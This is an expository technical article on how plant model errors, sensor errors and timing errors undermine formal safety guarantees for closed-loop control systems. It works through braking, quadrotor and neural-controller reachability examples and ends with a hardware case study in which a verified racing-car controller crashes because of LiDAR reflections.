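# Plant model uncertainty and the sim-to-real gap in closed-loop guarantees

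## What a closed-loop guarantee assumes about the physical system

A closed-loop guarantee is a proved statement about a machine and its controller running together. It might state that a car never touches the obstacle in front of it, or that a drone reaches its landing pad within a minute. Such guarantees are studied in control theory and in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Neural networks have made them more pressing, because nobody can tell how a network will steer by reading its weights. Every such proof is about equations that describe the machine. The real machine behaves differently because it has, for example, worn tyres, a weak battery and a slightly misaligned sensor. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap.

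### The loop and its reachable sets

The physical system under control is the plant. A sensor measures the plant, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator (a motor, a brake, a rudder) turns the command into force. With k counting time steps, three equations describe the circuit:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k)) + v(k)

u(k) = π(y(k))

The state x lists the positions, speeds and angles that the model tracks. The function f is the plant model, u is the command, and w is the disturbance, which covers wind, slopes, and any error in f that the engineer chooses to treat as external. The sensor reading y differs from the ideal reading h(x) by an error v. The controller π may be a few lines of code or a neural network. The actuator's behaviour is easy to overlook because it is included in f rather than given its own equation.

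A safety proof has to cover every run that these equations allow, and there are infinitely many. Proofs usually rely on the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can enter from given starting states under the allowed disturbances. For a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, the exact set is generally intractable, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. A method is sound if the set it computes always contains the whole reachable set. *Closing the Loop* (2026) states the resulting test as a sufficient condition only. The modelled system is safe if the computed sets miss the unsafe region at every step. If any of them touches that region, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the loop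 never enters.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four tools tried to verify neural controllers on 12 benchmark problems. Each result was "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". On a spacecraft-docking problem, the simulated runs from one tool, CORA, looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed grew too large to be useful, and the result was "unknown". More simulation would not have settled the matter, because a proof has to cover every possible run.

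Much of the cost depends on the shape of the sets. A popular choice is the zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope built from a centre c and generator vectors g₁ to g_p:

Z = { c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_p g_p, with every λ between −1 and 1 }

*Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) uses the fact that a linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, whose centre and generators are the original ones multiplied by the matrix. For example, if a vehicle's position is 0 ± 0.5 m and its speed is 10 ± 0.2 m/s, the zonotope of possible states has centre (0, 10) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). After 0.1 s at constant speed, the centre is (1, 10) and the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0.02, 0.2). The second generator now links a higher speed to a position further along. A box, with one interval per variable, loses that link, and the loss can compound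 with every step. A disturbance that ranges over its own zonotope adds its generators to the list.

The proof holds only for the unknown inputs in the disturbance set, so its value depends on what that set includes. In one of the competition's benchmarks, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the network issues an advisory each second and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the system when the pilot always picked the middle acceleration and falsified it when the pilot always picked the worst, even though the network and the equations were the same in both cases.

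### A vehicle that brakes

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a wall and its controller brakes fully once the wall is 11 m away. In the plant model, the brakes decelerate the vehicle at a = 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a), here 100/10 = 10 m, so the safety proof shows that the vehicle stops 1 m short of the wall. If the real brakes give only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 100/8 = 12.5 m and hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even though the proof contains no errors.

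The fix is to prove safety for all braking rates from 4 to 5 m/s². The braking rate, previously a constant in f, then becomes part of w in the loop equations, with that interval as its disturbance set. Stopping distances now range from 10 to 12.5 m, so safety can't be proved with 11 m of clearance. Either braking has to start at least 12.5 m out, or the clearance can stay at 11 m and the approach speed has to be at most about 9.4 m/s. The guarantee still holds if the rate varies within the interval during the stop, because the speed falls at least as fast as it would at a steady 4 m/s².

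All of this assumes that the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s². If a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle with the repaired proof and 12.5 m of clearance hits the wall at 5 m/s.

The problem is familiar on railways. In October 2024 two passenger trains collided near Talerddig in Mid Wales, on a line whose signalling system automatically brakes a train before it reaches the end of its permitted track. RAIL's *How the Mid Wales train collision has all the hallmarks of autumn* (2024) pointed out that brakes cannot stop a sliding train. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that one train had run past its authorised stopping position, and that contributing factors included its sanding equipment and low grip between wheel and rail. The investigators judged the grip low but not exceptional for that place in October.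 Although this case involved no theorem, a range of braking rates assumed for that line should include such conditions.

Many verification benchmarks use fixed parameter values instead of ranges. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, one cart slides on a frictionless surface, a pendulum has a friction coefficient of 0 and a gravitational constant of 1, and the quadrotor has a mass of exactly 1.4. Only a unicycle model of a car includes a bounded error term, of at most 0.0001 in either direction. These choices are reasonable because the competition is meant to compare tools, but a "verified" result in its tables does not guarantee anything about a particular drone.

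### Four sources of error

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts reality gaps into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. A slightly different division is more useful for guarantees, and the braking vehicle can illustrate every part of it.

A model's equations can have the right form but the wrong parameter values. Mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure precisely, and some of them change as the machine ages.

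**Missing dynamics** are physical effects that the model's equations leave out, such as brake delay, tyre slip, or the bending of a frame under load. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of battery voltage, which drops under load and with age and so reduces the motors' maximum torque, an effect that simulators rarely model. Adjusting the model's constants cannot correct such an omission. A large enough disturbance set may cover it, but the engineer has to know roughly how large the missing effect is.

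**Sensing error.** If the brakes deliver their full 5 m/s² but the rangefinder reads 1.5 m too long, the vehicle starts to brake 9.5 m from the wall when it needs 10 m to stop. Simulators commonly add Gaussian noise of fixed variance to each reading, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues describe real sensor noise as often correlated in time and dependent on the state, the lighting and the surface in view.

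**Timing and implementation error.** At 10 m/s, a 0.2 s lag between measurement and braking adds 2 m to the stopping distance, which is twice the 1 m margin. The software can also behave differently from the mathematical model. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), a verifier for programs on small industrial controllers, comes with a proof that every state the device can reach lies inside the model's reachable states. The proof assumes that a hardware description gives the right integer width and the true range of every input. For neural networks, even floating-point arithmetic can undermine a guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations on the machine that runs them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks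 to deceive, the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary networks.

The vehicle hits the wall in all four cases, so the crash alone does not reveal the cause. The fixes differ, and a better friction estimate, for example, will not help a vehicle whose brake command arrives late. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to expose dynamics errors, and comparing sensor streams in matched states and measuring end-to-end delay to expose observation errors.

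Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the expected divergence between simulated and real transitions over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. This average is suitable for training a controller when typical performance is the concern. But a proof that covers every disturbance in a set must use the largest error, because the average can be small even when the error in a critical manoeuvre is large.

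### Three forms of guarantee

The strictest guarantee is that the loop stays safe at every step for any sequence of disturbances w within given bounds. The proof for all braking rates from 4 to 5 m/s² has this form. This kind of guarantee needs no probabilities, but it is conservative because it gives a rare, strong gust as much weight as an ordinary breeze.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, the loop stays safe with probability at least 1−ε over the future noise, so rare failures are allowed. Proving this requires the distribution of the noise, which engineers seldom know, so they work from measurements instead. A guarantee built from measurements has a second parameter, the confidence 1−δ, which is the probability, over the random data, that the procedure does not certify something false.

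Probability and confidence are easy to confuse, so consider an example in which both are 99%. Engineers make 459 test stops, and the brakes give at least 4 m/s² in every one. If fewer than 99% of stops under those conditions reached 4 m/s², all 459 would do so less than 1% of the time, because 0.99 to the power 459 is about 0.0099. The engineers can therefore be 99% confident that at least 99% of stops reach 4 m/s². The probability is the chance that the next stop reaches 4 m/s², while the confidence accounts for the possibility that the 459 test stops were misleadingly lucky. Another 459 successful stops would raise the confidence in the same claim to 99.99%, but the claim would still allow one stop in a hundred to fall short.

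Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, bring all three forms together. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately".) They assume that f is known exactly and that the distribution of the disturbance d is unknown, and they draw M independent samples of it. They then look for a barrier function b that is zero or negative everywhere outside the safe region and satisfies b(f(x,d)) ≥ γb(x) inside it, for some γ between 0 and 1. If the inequality holds for every possible d, a state with positive b always leads to another state with positive b, and the system never leaves the safe region. The data-driven version enforces the inequality only for the M sampled disturbances, and the theorem becomes a probability inside a probability:

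P_data[ the procedure accepts ⇒ P_noise[ safe for k steps ] ≥ (1−ε)^k ] ≥ 1−δ

For barrier functions that are linear in m unknown coefficients, M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples are enough. With m = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, that comes to 4,764 samples. Reducing δ to one in a billion raises the number to 6,145, while reducing ε by a factor of ten requires ten times the data. Over 100 steps, the 99% per-step bound given by ε = 0.01 falls to about 37%, but δ stays the same because the engineers drew the data only once.

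If a thousand vehicles run on one certificate, the failures that ε allows can affect them one at a time, whereas the failure that δ allows is a false certificate, which all thousand share. The formula limits how often the procedure accepts a false certificate among all data sets it might see, including those it rejects. A procedure that accepts only one data set in a thousand could therefore satisfy the formula with δ = 0.001 even if every certificate it issued were false.

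*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the guarantee from k steps to all future time, again assuming that f is known. Neither ε nor δ accounts for errors in f or for samples taken under conditions other than those the guarantee is meant to cover, such as test stops made in July being used to support a figure for October.

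### What follows from a false premise

Each of these guarantees has the form "if the plant behaves as modelled, then it is safe". *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates this with Platzer's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, which can prove a safety property of a bouncing ball from a file called bouncing-ball.kyx. Renaming the file car.kyx and repeating the proof would not make any car safer, because the file would still model a ball.

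Platzer proves that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. To keep the notation simple, he assumes a damping coefficient of 1, so the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The proof is valid, but no real ball meets this assumption. A real ball still never rises above H, because it loses speed at every bounce. A correct proof from a false premise therefore does not establish whether the hardware is safe or unsafe. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly argue, from an engineering perspective, that a simulator cannot replicate reality exactly and does not need to if the controller is robust to the differences. If a machine crashes despite a correct proof that it will not, at least one premise was false, though the crash does not show which.

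Some bad premises are visible in the model itself. In Platzer's notation, a model can contain tests, and a safety proof doesn't cover runs that fail them. An assumption that is too strong can therefore exclude the runs in which the car crashes, allowing a faulty controller to be proved safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines modelling errors that allow such a proof for an automated-driving controller, and derives conditions under which the proof cannot succeed. Those conditions detect mistakes in how the parts of a model fit together, but not a braking rate of 5 that should be 4, because nothing in the model contradicts it.

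*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), a paper on provable safety layers for AI agents, suggests correcting that kind of error by moving either the model closer to reality or reality closer to the model. Widening the range of braking rates changes the model, while sanding the rails changes reality. Checking whether the range then fits the brakes requires measurement, including conformance tests, which check for a defined relation between the behaviour of the model and that of the hardware.

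## A neural-controlled quadrotor under bounded disturbances

Widening a disturbance set is easy when the controller is a rule such as "brake fully at 11 m", but harder when it is a neural network. Each disturbance changes the sensor reading, which changes the network's output, and the proof has to bound the combined effect. Two papers study neural controllers on the same pair of simulated plants. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) assumes that both plant models are exact. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) adds bounded noise to one of them, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors).

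### The two plants

The simpler plant is a double integrator, a mass that slides along a line and responds to a commanded acceleration u. With position p, velocity v and a time step of one second, its equations are:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + 0.5u(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

Hu and colleagues trained a network to bring the mass to rest near the origin. The network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, learned to imitate a model predictive controller from 2,420 pairs of state and command. At every step, that controller plans ten steps ahead and carries out only the first command of the plan. Hu and colleagues then proved a reach-avoid property, meaning that the loop reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe one. From every starting position between 2.5 and 3, with a starting velocity within ±0.25, the mass arrives within 0.25 of the origin, at a speed of at most 0.25, after six steps.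 On the way, its position stays within ±5 and its velocity within ±1.

The quadrotor model's six states are three positions and three velocities. The network commands the pitch angle θ, the roll angle φ and the thrust τ. The horizontal accelerations are g tan θ and −g tan φ, and the vertical acceleration is τ − g. If tan θ and tan φ count as the commands, the plant equation is linear, which both papers need. In the model, the drone tilts instantly, whereas a real one takes time to rotate.

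A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, again trained to imitate a predictive controller, controlled this drone. Hu and colleagues verified that the drone reaches a target box after one second, in ten steps of 0.1 s, from any start within about 5 cm of a chosen point. But by their published numbers, one coordinate has to drop from about 4.7 m to 3.5 m or less in that second, which is impossible at the stated speed limit of 1 m/s in each direction, so the proof can't have covered the speed limit as printed.

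### One step of the computation

Both networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z lies between −1 and 3. Over that range, the neuron's output never rises above the line 0.75(z+1) and never falls below the line z. Everett and colleagues use CROWN, a method for verifying networks in isolation, to combine such lines layer by layer until two linear functions enclose the whole network:

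Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α

These bounds hold for every reading y in a given set. The larger the set, the further apart the two functions usually lie.

The next step is to substitute the bounds into the plant equation. Take a plant with one state, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where x is between −1 and 1, the disturbance w is at most 0.05 in size and the sensor error v is at most 0.02. Suppose that for every reading y between −1.02 and 1.02, the network's command lies between −0.5y − 0.1 and −0.5y + 0.1. Since y = x + v, the next state satisfies

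x(k+1) ≤ x − 0.5(x + v) + 0.1 + w = 0.5x − 0.5v + 0.1 + w

The right-hand side is at most 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.66, and by symmetry the next state is at least −0.66. The next step takes the interval from −0.66 to 0.66 as its input, and CROWN computes new lines over this narrower range.

With several states and commands, the method bounds one coordinate at a time. It uses the upper line for a command that pushes the coordinate up and the lower line for a command that pushes it down. It then maximises a linear function over the current set of states. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Everett and colleagues call the method Reach-LP.

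A cruder approach would use only the range of the network's output. In the example, the command lies between −0.61 and 0.61, so this approach would bound the next state between −1.66 and 1.66. The real loop shrinks the set of states, but the computed set would grow because the calculation pairs x = 1 with a command that the network outputs only near x = −1.

Reach-SDP defines each ReLU neuron exactly by requiring its output q to satisfy q ≥ z, q ≥ 0 and q(q − z) = 0, where z is the neuron's input before the ReLU is applied. The method adds up these conditions for all neurons with adjustable weights, and a semidefinite programme (a more computationally demanding optimisation, over matrices) searches for the weights that give the smallest enclosing set. The resulting sets are tighter than those of Reach-LP, but the original formulation has no disturbance term, so it doesn't guarantee a bound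 on the worst-case noise.

### Run times and tightness

Everett and colleagues compared six variants on the double integrator without noise, using a smaller network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1. The first two methods in the table use only the range of the network's output. The "split" versions divide the starting set into 16 parts and analyse each separately.

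| Method | Run time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, split | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, split | 0.263 | 34 |

Splitting makes Reach-LP about six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP in less than a hundredth of the time. The paper says unsplit Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than unsplit Reach-SDP, but the run times it lists give about 2,500. Split Reach-LP still has an error of 34, which means the computed set has 35 times the area of the sampled box, or sides about six times as long on average. This ratio somewhat overstates how loose the set is, since simulations miss some reachable states. The network also drives all runs towards the origin, so the sampled box is small and a modest excess produces a large ratio.

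*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported bounds ten times tighter than Reach-SDP's in half the time. The later paper replaces the linear programme with a formula when the set of states is a box, which cuts the unsplit run from 0.229 s to 0.017 s without changing the result. The method also scales to larger problems. It took less than 0.75 s for networks of up to ten hidden layers, where Reach-SDP took more than 800 s, and about 25 s for a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station.

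For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues added a sensor error of up to 0.001 in every state and a disturbance of up to 0.005 in every state equation. Reach-LP took 0.11 s to compute bounds on the reachable states over 12 steps, or 1.2 s of flight. The sensor bound covers errors in a direct reading of all six states. A real drone usually has to estimate its velocity, though, and an estimator's error depends on what happened earlier in the flight.

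These bounds demonstrate the method but are too small to cover an ordinary modelling error. In the acceleration equations, the disturbance bound is 0.005 m/s². A battery mount or a small camera can add 1% to a drone's mass. Hovering takes about 9.8 m/s² of thrust per unit mass, so if the model leaves out that 1%, its vertical acceleration is off by about 0.1 m/s², twenty times the bound. If the bound applied instead to the change in velocity over each 0.1 s step, it would amount to 0.05 m/s², still only half the error.

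### How errors build up

A loop with one state shows the long-run effect of such errors exactly:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), with w between −0.1 and 0.1

Here x could be a drone's deviation from its intended height, with the controller removing a tenth of it at every step. If x is within ±1, the next value has magnitude at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so x never leaves that range, which engineers call an invariant set. No smaller bound works, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes x from 0 to 0.65 in ten steps and ever closer to 1 after that. In general, for a coefficient a and a disturbance of at most W, the invariant bound is W/(1 − a).

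Doubling the disturbance bound to 0.2 doubles the invariant bound to 2. The invariant bound also rises to 2 if w stays within 0.1 but the coefficient can be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, because at 0.95 the controller removes only 5% of the deviation at each step, which gives 0.1/0.05 = 2. An error of less than 6% in one coefficient therefore raises the bound as much as doubling the disturbance does. The two changes together raise it to 4. If the coefficient can reach 1, no bound exists, because a steady disturbance can then add 0.1 to the deviation at every step indefinitely.

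A proof that covers only a few steps can hide how strongly the coefficient affects the long-run bound. The quadrotor analysis covers twelve steps. Starting from x = 0 under the steady disturbance, the loop reaches 0.72 after twelve steps with a coefficient of 0.9 and 0.92 with a coefficient of 0.95. That difference looks mild, but the long-run bounds differ by a factor of two.

### Constants that are unknown but fixed

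Uncertainty is parametric when a constant, such as a mass, is known only within a range. One way to handle it is to let the constant take any value in its interval at every step. Another is to make it an extra state s with the equation s(k+1) = s(k), so that its value is uncertain at the start but stays fixed after that.

Whether an analysis treats an uncertain parameter as fixed or time-varying can greatly change its result. Suppose a drone's true speed is s times its commanded speed, with s between 0.9 and 1.1. The drone is commanded to fly out at 1 m/s for ten seconds, then back at the same speed for ten seconds. If s is fixed, the drone ends where it started, whatever the value of s. If s may vary during the flight, the drone could fly out 11 m and come back only 9 m, so the analysis can guarantee only that it ends within 2 m of its starting point.

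If s is added as a state, a zonotope can represent the cancellation. After the outward leg, one generator links an extra 0.1 in s to an extra 1 m of distance, and the return leg brings the distance part of that generator back to zero. A box loses this link, so it gives 2 m again.

Treating a constant as freely varying is sound, because the analysis also covers constant sequences, but it can be very pessimistic. A pendulum with a little friction comes to rest if its length is fixed. If the length varies, the swings can grow, as they do when a child on a swing changes its effective length by raising and lowering their weight in time with the motion. An analysis that lets the length vary would have to allow for this growth, even if the real pendulum's length is fixed. In the scalar loop the two treatments agree, because the worst case is a constant 0.95.

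The opposite substitution is unsound, because a proof that holds s constant does not cover a flight in which s falls as the battery drains.

Extra states also make the mathematics harder. In a neural loop the command u depends on the state, so s times u is a product of two uncertain quantities, and the problem is no longer linear. Everett and colleagues require the matrices of the plant equation to be known and leave uncertain matrices to future work. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which works backwards from a target set to the states that lead to it, also assumes known dynamics. Tools for nonlinear plants can bound such products, and other methods carry a set of possible matrices, called a matrix zonotope, through the computation.

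### Model error as a disturbance

Engineers often avoid the difficulty by including the entire model error in the disturbance w. If the true plant is F and the model is f, the error is e(x,u) = F(x,u) − f(x,u). If the disturbance set contains every value of e, whatever its source, the model's reachable set contains every state the real plant can reach. The bound on e may come from physics or test data, but it holds only for some range of states and commands.

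The scalar loop shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.95 but the model uses 0.9, so the error is 0.05x. Engineers who test the machine within ±1 find an error of at most 0.05 and raise the disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.15, which raises the invariant bound to 1.5. But the loop can now reach states beyond ±1, where nobody measured the error and it can exceed 0.05. At 1.5 the error is 0.075, which raises the invariant bound to 1.75, and at 1.75 it is 0.0875, which raises the bound to 1.875. The corrections shrink and the bound settles at 2, the same value as for the range of coefficients. If the true coefficient were 1, every correction would be as large as the last and the bound would never settle.

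To avoid circular reasoning, a valid proof must pick a region, bound the error throughout it, compute the reachable set with that bound, and check that the set lies inside the region. If it does, the loop never reaches a state where the bound could fail. If the set extends outside the region, the check is inconclusive because the error bound may not hold there.

The quadrotor model omits air drag, which grows roughly with the square of speed. A disturbance bound measured in flights of up to 1 m/s, the model's nominal limit, would be too small by a factor of about four at 2 m/s. The verified manoeuvre has to exceed 1 m/s to reach its target in time, so the bound would not hold for all of it.

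Moving a parameter error into w also discards information. In the scalar loop, when x is within ±2, an error of up to 0.05x becomes a disturbance of up to 0.1, and both descriptions give an invariant bound of 2. If the wind stops, the parametric description guarantees that x returns to 0, because the loop's coefficient is at most 0.95. The additive description guarantees only that x eventually comes close to the range ±1, because it still allows a disturbance of 0.1 at every step.

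### Larger disturbance sets

A large enough disturbance set would contain whatever error the engineers had overlooked, but enlarging the set reduces the margin that the proof needs. If the scalar loop has to stay within ±1.5, the proof works for disturbances of up to 0.15. With a bound of 0.2 it fails, even if the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1 and the machine never goes beyond ±1.

Neural controllers make this worse because a larger disturbance produces a larger set of states, which loosens the linear bounds on the network, and the looser bounds enlarge the next set further. Splitting the starting set helps less here than in the noise-free comparison because the disturbance widens every part again at each step.

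If the disturbances can be large enough, no controller can meet the specification, and better analysis won't help. The double integrator has to finish within 0.25 of the origin. If a disturbance can shift its position by more than 0.25 in the last step, no later command can correct it. The quadrotor can tilt by at most 20°, which limits its sideways acceleration to about 3.6 m/s² in the model. No controller can therefore meet the specification if the disturbance set includes a steady sideways push of 4 m/s².

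In other cases a safe controller exists but is too conservative to be useful. With 11 m of clearance, the braking vehicle's speed limit falls from 9.4 to 4.7 m/s if engineers allow for brakes that deliver 1 m/s² instead of 4, and to zero if they allow for complete brake failure. The disturbance set should be large only where there is a physical reason for it. The ±0.005 in the quadrotor's position equations, for example, is hard to justify as plant error, because the rate of change of position is velocity by definition.

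### Plant uncertainty in the 2026 competition

In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, only the unicycle model includes a plant error, a term of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the model in 8.0, 10.5 and 7.1 s, and the fourth tool, immrax, has no listed result. The error has little effect. If the commands stayed the same, it would change the speed by at most 0.001 and the position by at most 0.005 over the ten-second run, and the narrower side of the target is 0.4 wide.

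JuliaReach models this error as a constant with an uncertain initial value, which covers a steady bias but not an error that changes sign during the run. This also shows that an existing tool can analyze a neural control loop with an unknown constant, so uncertain masses and friction coefficients are absent partly because of the choice of benchmarks.

In the aircraft benchmark, the uncertainty lies in the pilot's response. Each second for ten seconds, the pilot can choose from up to three accelerations, and the specification requires the aircraft to stay safe under every permitted choice. CROWN-Reach tested the same two fixed strategies as CORA, and JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration. Always picking the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder may still miss the worst case, because each acceleration also affects which advisory the network issues next.

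Changing how the control loop is modeled can reverse a verification result even when every constant stays the same. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 s and holds it between updates. Three tools verified that version. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, and with such a controller it found a run that violates the specification.

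An uncertain mass would be most useful in the competition's 12-state quadrotor, which models the rotation that the six-state version leaves out. That benchmark is hard to verify even with an exact mass. CORA verified it in 33 s, but CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach verified it only after its developers made the range of starting positions and velocities a hundred times narrower.

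## A verified neural controller on a small racing car

The quadrotor and the sliding mass of the previous section exist only as equations. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural controllers for a real F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, and then drove it. The car had to take a right-angled corner in a hallway without hitting a wall, and the controller's only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams.

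### The car and its sensor

The plant model is a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. With position (p, q), speed s, heading θ, throttle u and steering angle δ, the rates of change are:

p′ = s cos θ

q′ = s sin θ

s′ = 1.633(0.2(u − 4) − s)

θ′ = s tan δ / 0.45

Ivanov and colleagues held the throttle at 16, so the car's speed settles at 2.4 m/s and the network controls only the steering. It can steer up to 15° either way. The sensor delivers ten scans a second, and the car travels up to 24 cm between scans. The model ignores sideways slip because most verification tools can't handle the arctangent in the slip formula. Leaving out slip made no significant difference to the predictions.

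The LiDAR sends out 1,081 rays across 270°, and each returns the distance to the first obstacle, up to 5 m. The sensor model uses only geometry, so a ray that leaves at an angle α from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away gives a reading of d/cos α. For a wall 0.75 m away, turning the car by one degree can change the reading of a ray at 80° from 4.32 m to 4.79 m, while the reading of a ray perpendicular to the wall barely changes. A small uncertainty in heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs.

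Near the corner, it may also be uncertain which wall a ray hits. The proof has to cover every possible combination, so the work grows exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues therefore gave their networks only 21, 41 or 61 rays.

### Training and proof

The researchers trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in simulation. The car gained 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. A penalty for steering on the straights encouraged smooth driving, which is easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a command will lead to, and TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. All the controllers had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The researchers trained three networks with 21 rays for each combination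 of algorithm and size, twelve in total. They trained another four with more rays, all using TD3.

The property to prove was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway, stays more than 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s. That is long enough to take the corner and get about halfway down the next hallway.

The verification tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. This works for neurons with smooth activations such as tanh, because tanh solves a simple differential equation. A second tool, Flow*, then over-approximates the reachable set for the car and the network together. To keep the sets small, Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting strip into slices 0.5 cm wide and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

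Ivanov and colleagues completed proofs only for controllers that use 21 rays, about 2% of the sensor's total. They verified ten of the twelve 21-ray networks, and the proofs for the other two had not finished after ten hours on the narrowest slices. The smaller 41-ray network passed on 98 of its 100 slices, but they stopped the last two after 24 hours, so it is not fully verified. The proofs for the larger 41-ray network and both 61-ray networks did not finish.

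Even these took a long time to verify. The slowest network averaged 6.4 hours per slice, or more than ten days of processor time for all 40 slices, though an 80-core machine can work on them in parallel. The network accounted for only 5 to 20% of the verification time, and most of the rest was spent on the plant and its sensor model.

### The hardware runs

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray networks on the car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They ran each network for 7 s at a time, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unaltered.

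| Network | Slice width in proof | Crashes in 10 runs, covered | Crashes in 10 runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 1 | 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 1 | 8 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | not verified | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 3 | 6 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | not verified | 1 | 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 2 | 1 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 0 | 1 |
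| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 0 | 1 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 1 | 1 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 1 | 5 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 1 | 1 |

All ten verified networks crashed at least once in the uncovered hallway, with 36 crashes in 100 runs. With the surfaces covered, seven of the ten still crashed at least once, with 10 crashes in 100 runs. These figures count only contact with a wall. The proved property also rules out coming within 0.3 m of a wall, so some runs recorded as safe may have violated it too.

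The figure of five crashes for the second TD3 network with 128 neurons is doubtful. An earlier version of the study, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), lists one crash, as does a later paper that reuses the data. If the lower figure is right, the verified networks crashed 32 times in the uncovered hallway.

In the covered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 90% of runs and the two unverified networks in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result in this setting is "strongly correlated with safe performance", but we can't conclude from these runs that passing verification made a network safer. The data do support the claim that most runs were safe when the sensor model was roughly right.

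In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm predicted whether a run was safe far better than verification did. All six TD3 networks passed verification, and TD3 networks handled reflections much better, so the overall comparison of 64% safe runs for verified networks against 40% for unverified ones is misleading. Among the DDPG networks alone, the verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 runs and the unverified ones in 8 of 20.

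Slice width might have predicted crashes more finely, since a network that needs narrow slices tends to be more sensitive to its inputs. Networks verified with 0.5 cm slices crashed in 18 of 70 uncovered runs, while those that needed 0.2 cm slices crashed in 18 of 30. The training algorithm could again explain the difference. The only DDPG network verified with 0.5 cm slices crashed in eight of ten runs.

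### The premise that failed

In the loop equations, a sensor reading is y = h(x) + v. In the proof, h was the geometric formula and the error v was zero. But a laser beam can bounce away from a reflective surface instead of returning, and the LiDAR then reports its maximum range, as if there were no wall in that direction. For a wall 0.75 m away, the error is 4.25 m. In the uncovered hallway, several rays failed at once near the corner, so the network received a scan with an opening where there was a wall.

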